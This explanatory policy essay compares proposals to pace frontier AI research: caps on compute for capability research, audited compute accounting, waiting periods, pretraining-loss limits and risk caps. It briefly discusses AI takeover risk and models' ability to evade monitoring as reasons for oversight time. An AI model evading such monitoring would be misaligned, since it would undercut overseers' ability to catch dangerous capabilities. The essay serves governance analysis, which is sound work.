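The simplest rule is a temporary pause, in which the government could require companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. Companies could prepare for the pause by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently during it. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a pause as a stopgap.

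Another option is to set minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and nearly all the code from the research they count toward the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

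However, companies might keep their best models' code out of experiments they have to publish, so those experiments would reveal less about the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of 5% and raising it once the rules work.

Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The government would choose either this rule or the minimum shares.

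The last option is for the government to limit the risk that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors would estimate that risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the total risk would be about 40%. The AI Futures Project calls the 1% threshold "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

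The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk limit the best of the four, because companies would benefit from anything that made their work safer, such as choosing a less efficient but safer design. But the risk estimates would depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

### Accounting for compute

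A regulator can't enforce a minimum share of compute without knowing what a company does with its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every other rule has the same problem. For example, a company could break a nine-month lag rule by running newer models on chips the auditors didn't know about.

Dean and Larsen describe an accounting scheme with four steps. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, along with who ran it, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data. For customers' jobs, it includes whether the company uses the results in training.

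The company then uses both AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. A job counts as capability research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also helps safety. Training runs, experiments, and AI agents that assist with them all count. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.

In the third step, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research. Dean and Larsen want companies to face legal penalties for false figures. One way to do this is to include the figures in financial reports.

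Finally, an independent auditor has to check the figures by confirming that the company described its jobs accurately and logged all its chips. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic scheme, but they estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures it already publishes on its own compute.

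In Dean and Larsen's example, a company moves most of its research compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% includes two percentage points of compute that serves customers but also produces training data.

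### How much a cap would slow research

If the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute is one half, as in Gan's model of a pause, the company's research speed falls to

(20 ÷ 66)<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.55

or 55% of what it was. Tadepalli uses an exponent of 0.45 for research compute, which gives 58%. If AI did nearly all of the research, the speed might fall to 30%, because the cap would also apply to AI researchers.

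If a rule cuts AI research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, research returns to its old speed once the company's total compute has grown 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. That takes about ten months if compute doubles every six months, whatever the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute.

A company without a cap would have sped up during those ten months, so the capped company is still behind. But it always has as much research compute as it would have had ten months earlier without the cap, so the cap never delays it by more than ten months in total.

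The table uses the same assumptions to show how long a twelve-month oversight window would last under different caps.

| Cap on capability research | Research speed at first | Length of the window (months) | Longest possible delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (66%) | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 55% | 18 | 10 |
| 15% | 48% | 20 | 13 |
| 5% | 28% | 27 | 22 |

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, close to the limit in the table. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

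To keep research from speeding up again, a regulator would have to lower the cap as compute grew. In this example, the cap would fall from 20% to 5% after one year. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests a fixed limit on the total amount of research compute, which would have the same effect without yearly changes. Either way, the company would build up compute that it could move to research. If the government lifted a 20% cap, research would become 1.8 times as fast almost immediately.

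Shifting a fixed percentage of compute away from AI research also adds most of the extra time early in takeoff. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

A company could also move compute from serving customers to safety research without cutting capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that doing this early in takeoff lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is, and the shift would not give overseers more time, because dangerous capabilities would not arrive any later.

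### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

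Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. It could still sell the model, and its researchers could keep using older ones.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of this and of two steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

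| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every new model, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has promised to adopt the 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Parekh, it is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland calculates that this second delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime.

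The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude during takeoff, so the waiting periods would total twelve weeks. The actual delay would be shorter because older models would keep working.

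A waiting period has a larger effect when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the research speed that the newest AI makes possible doubles every 18 months. Research with a nine-month-old model then runs at 71% of the speed possible with the newest one. If the speed doubles every three months, that figure falls to 12.5%. People who doubt that AI will speed up research that much might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

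elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute, since the cap slows progress immediately and the wait matters more later. A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would do this from April 2027. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

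### Limits on pretraining loss

Companies could agree to limit how good a model may become instead of limiting compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss means a better model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set the common limits described earlier. Before crossing a limit, companies might need a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

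Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure of loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). GPT-4.5 scored about 0.876 on this measure.

A limit on how low a model's loss is allowed to go might soon start to restrict companies. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. If the limit were set 0.05 below the current best model's loss, companies would reach it in about four months at the recent rate, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

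Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Second, developers can change the measured loss through choices about training and test format. Third, a limit might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

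OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If companies had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, they could still have made most of the progress that OpenAI made in those years.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit than OpenAI's.

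Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could fairly easily create a shared test. They are more worried that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied. A company that later broke the limit could use them all at once, and a rival could steal them. They also suspect that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. They still support the limit because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add to it later.

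Kaplan would track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Limits that apply only after a warning

IFP proposes to slow research only if it becomes dangerous. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

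This approach could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because someone who expects no dangerous acceleration also expects the limits never to apply. IFP accepts that, even with the limits, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

But a threshold works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed it. METR published its judgement about Anthropic's July 2026 models almost four months later. Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore preparations, such as requiring companies to disclose more about automated research and giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

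### What each rule promises

| Rule | Promise | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute for capability research | A slower pace, until compute grows back | Compute that could return to research |
| Waiting period for new models | A fixed delay for each model | Models that researchers can't use yet |
| Limit on pretraining loss | A halt to better pre-training until monitoring improves | Unused training methods |
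| Maximum monthly risk | A limit on risk | Depends on how companies meet it |
| Conditional threshold | No limit until a warning sign appears | Nothing before the threshold |

A waiting period guarantees overseers some time with a finished model before it starts to speed up research. But 60 to 90 days would at most cover the testing in the earlier hypothetical case, where testing took three months and the full response took ten. A cap gives overseers more time at every stage, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe.

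Only the limit on risk directly targets what people ultimately want from these rules, which is a low chance of catastrophe. It is also the hardest to enforce, because nobody can directly measure that chance the way an auditor can count chip-hours.

### Objections and replies

Misclassifying compute could substantially weaken a cap. If a company under a 20% cap mislabelled a further 6% of its total compute, it would be using 26% for capability research, and research would run at 63% of its pre-cap speed instead of 55%. Under a 5% cap, the same error would more than double the company's research compute.

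Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary between capability research and other work is fuzzy. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. This makes a cap on compute for capability research harder to evade, but some safety experiments would have to compete with capability research for a smaller pool of compute.

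Opponents also worry that American companies would fall behind China. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies cut capability research from 66% to 20% of their compute and Chinese companies stayed at 66%, the United States would still have 2.7 times as much research compute as China. But if three American companies split that research compute equally while China pooled all of its own, each American company would have slightly less than China.

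The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind American companies but would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because it learns from their models and methods. Limits in the United States alone could therefore provide about a year of extra time. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and would therefore require an agreement with China.

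Another objection is that the leading companies might shape the rules to protect themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A percentage cap preserves existing advantages, since a company with ten times its rival's compute may still use ten times as much for research.

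Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 27 does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules. The AI Futures Project says a compute cap would be harder for a government to misuse than a risk assessment, because the same percentage applies to every company.

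Voluntary limits could also conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company can avoid the problem by slowing down on its own, but it may then lose customers to rivals that don't. Dean and Larsen hope audited disclosures would show each company that the others had slowed down and encourage it to do the same without a formal agreement. A law requiring every large developer to slow down would be safer for the companies, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.
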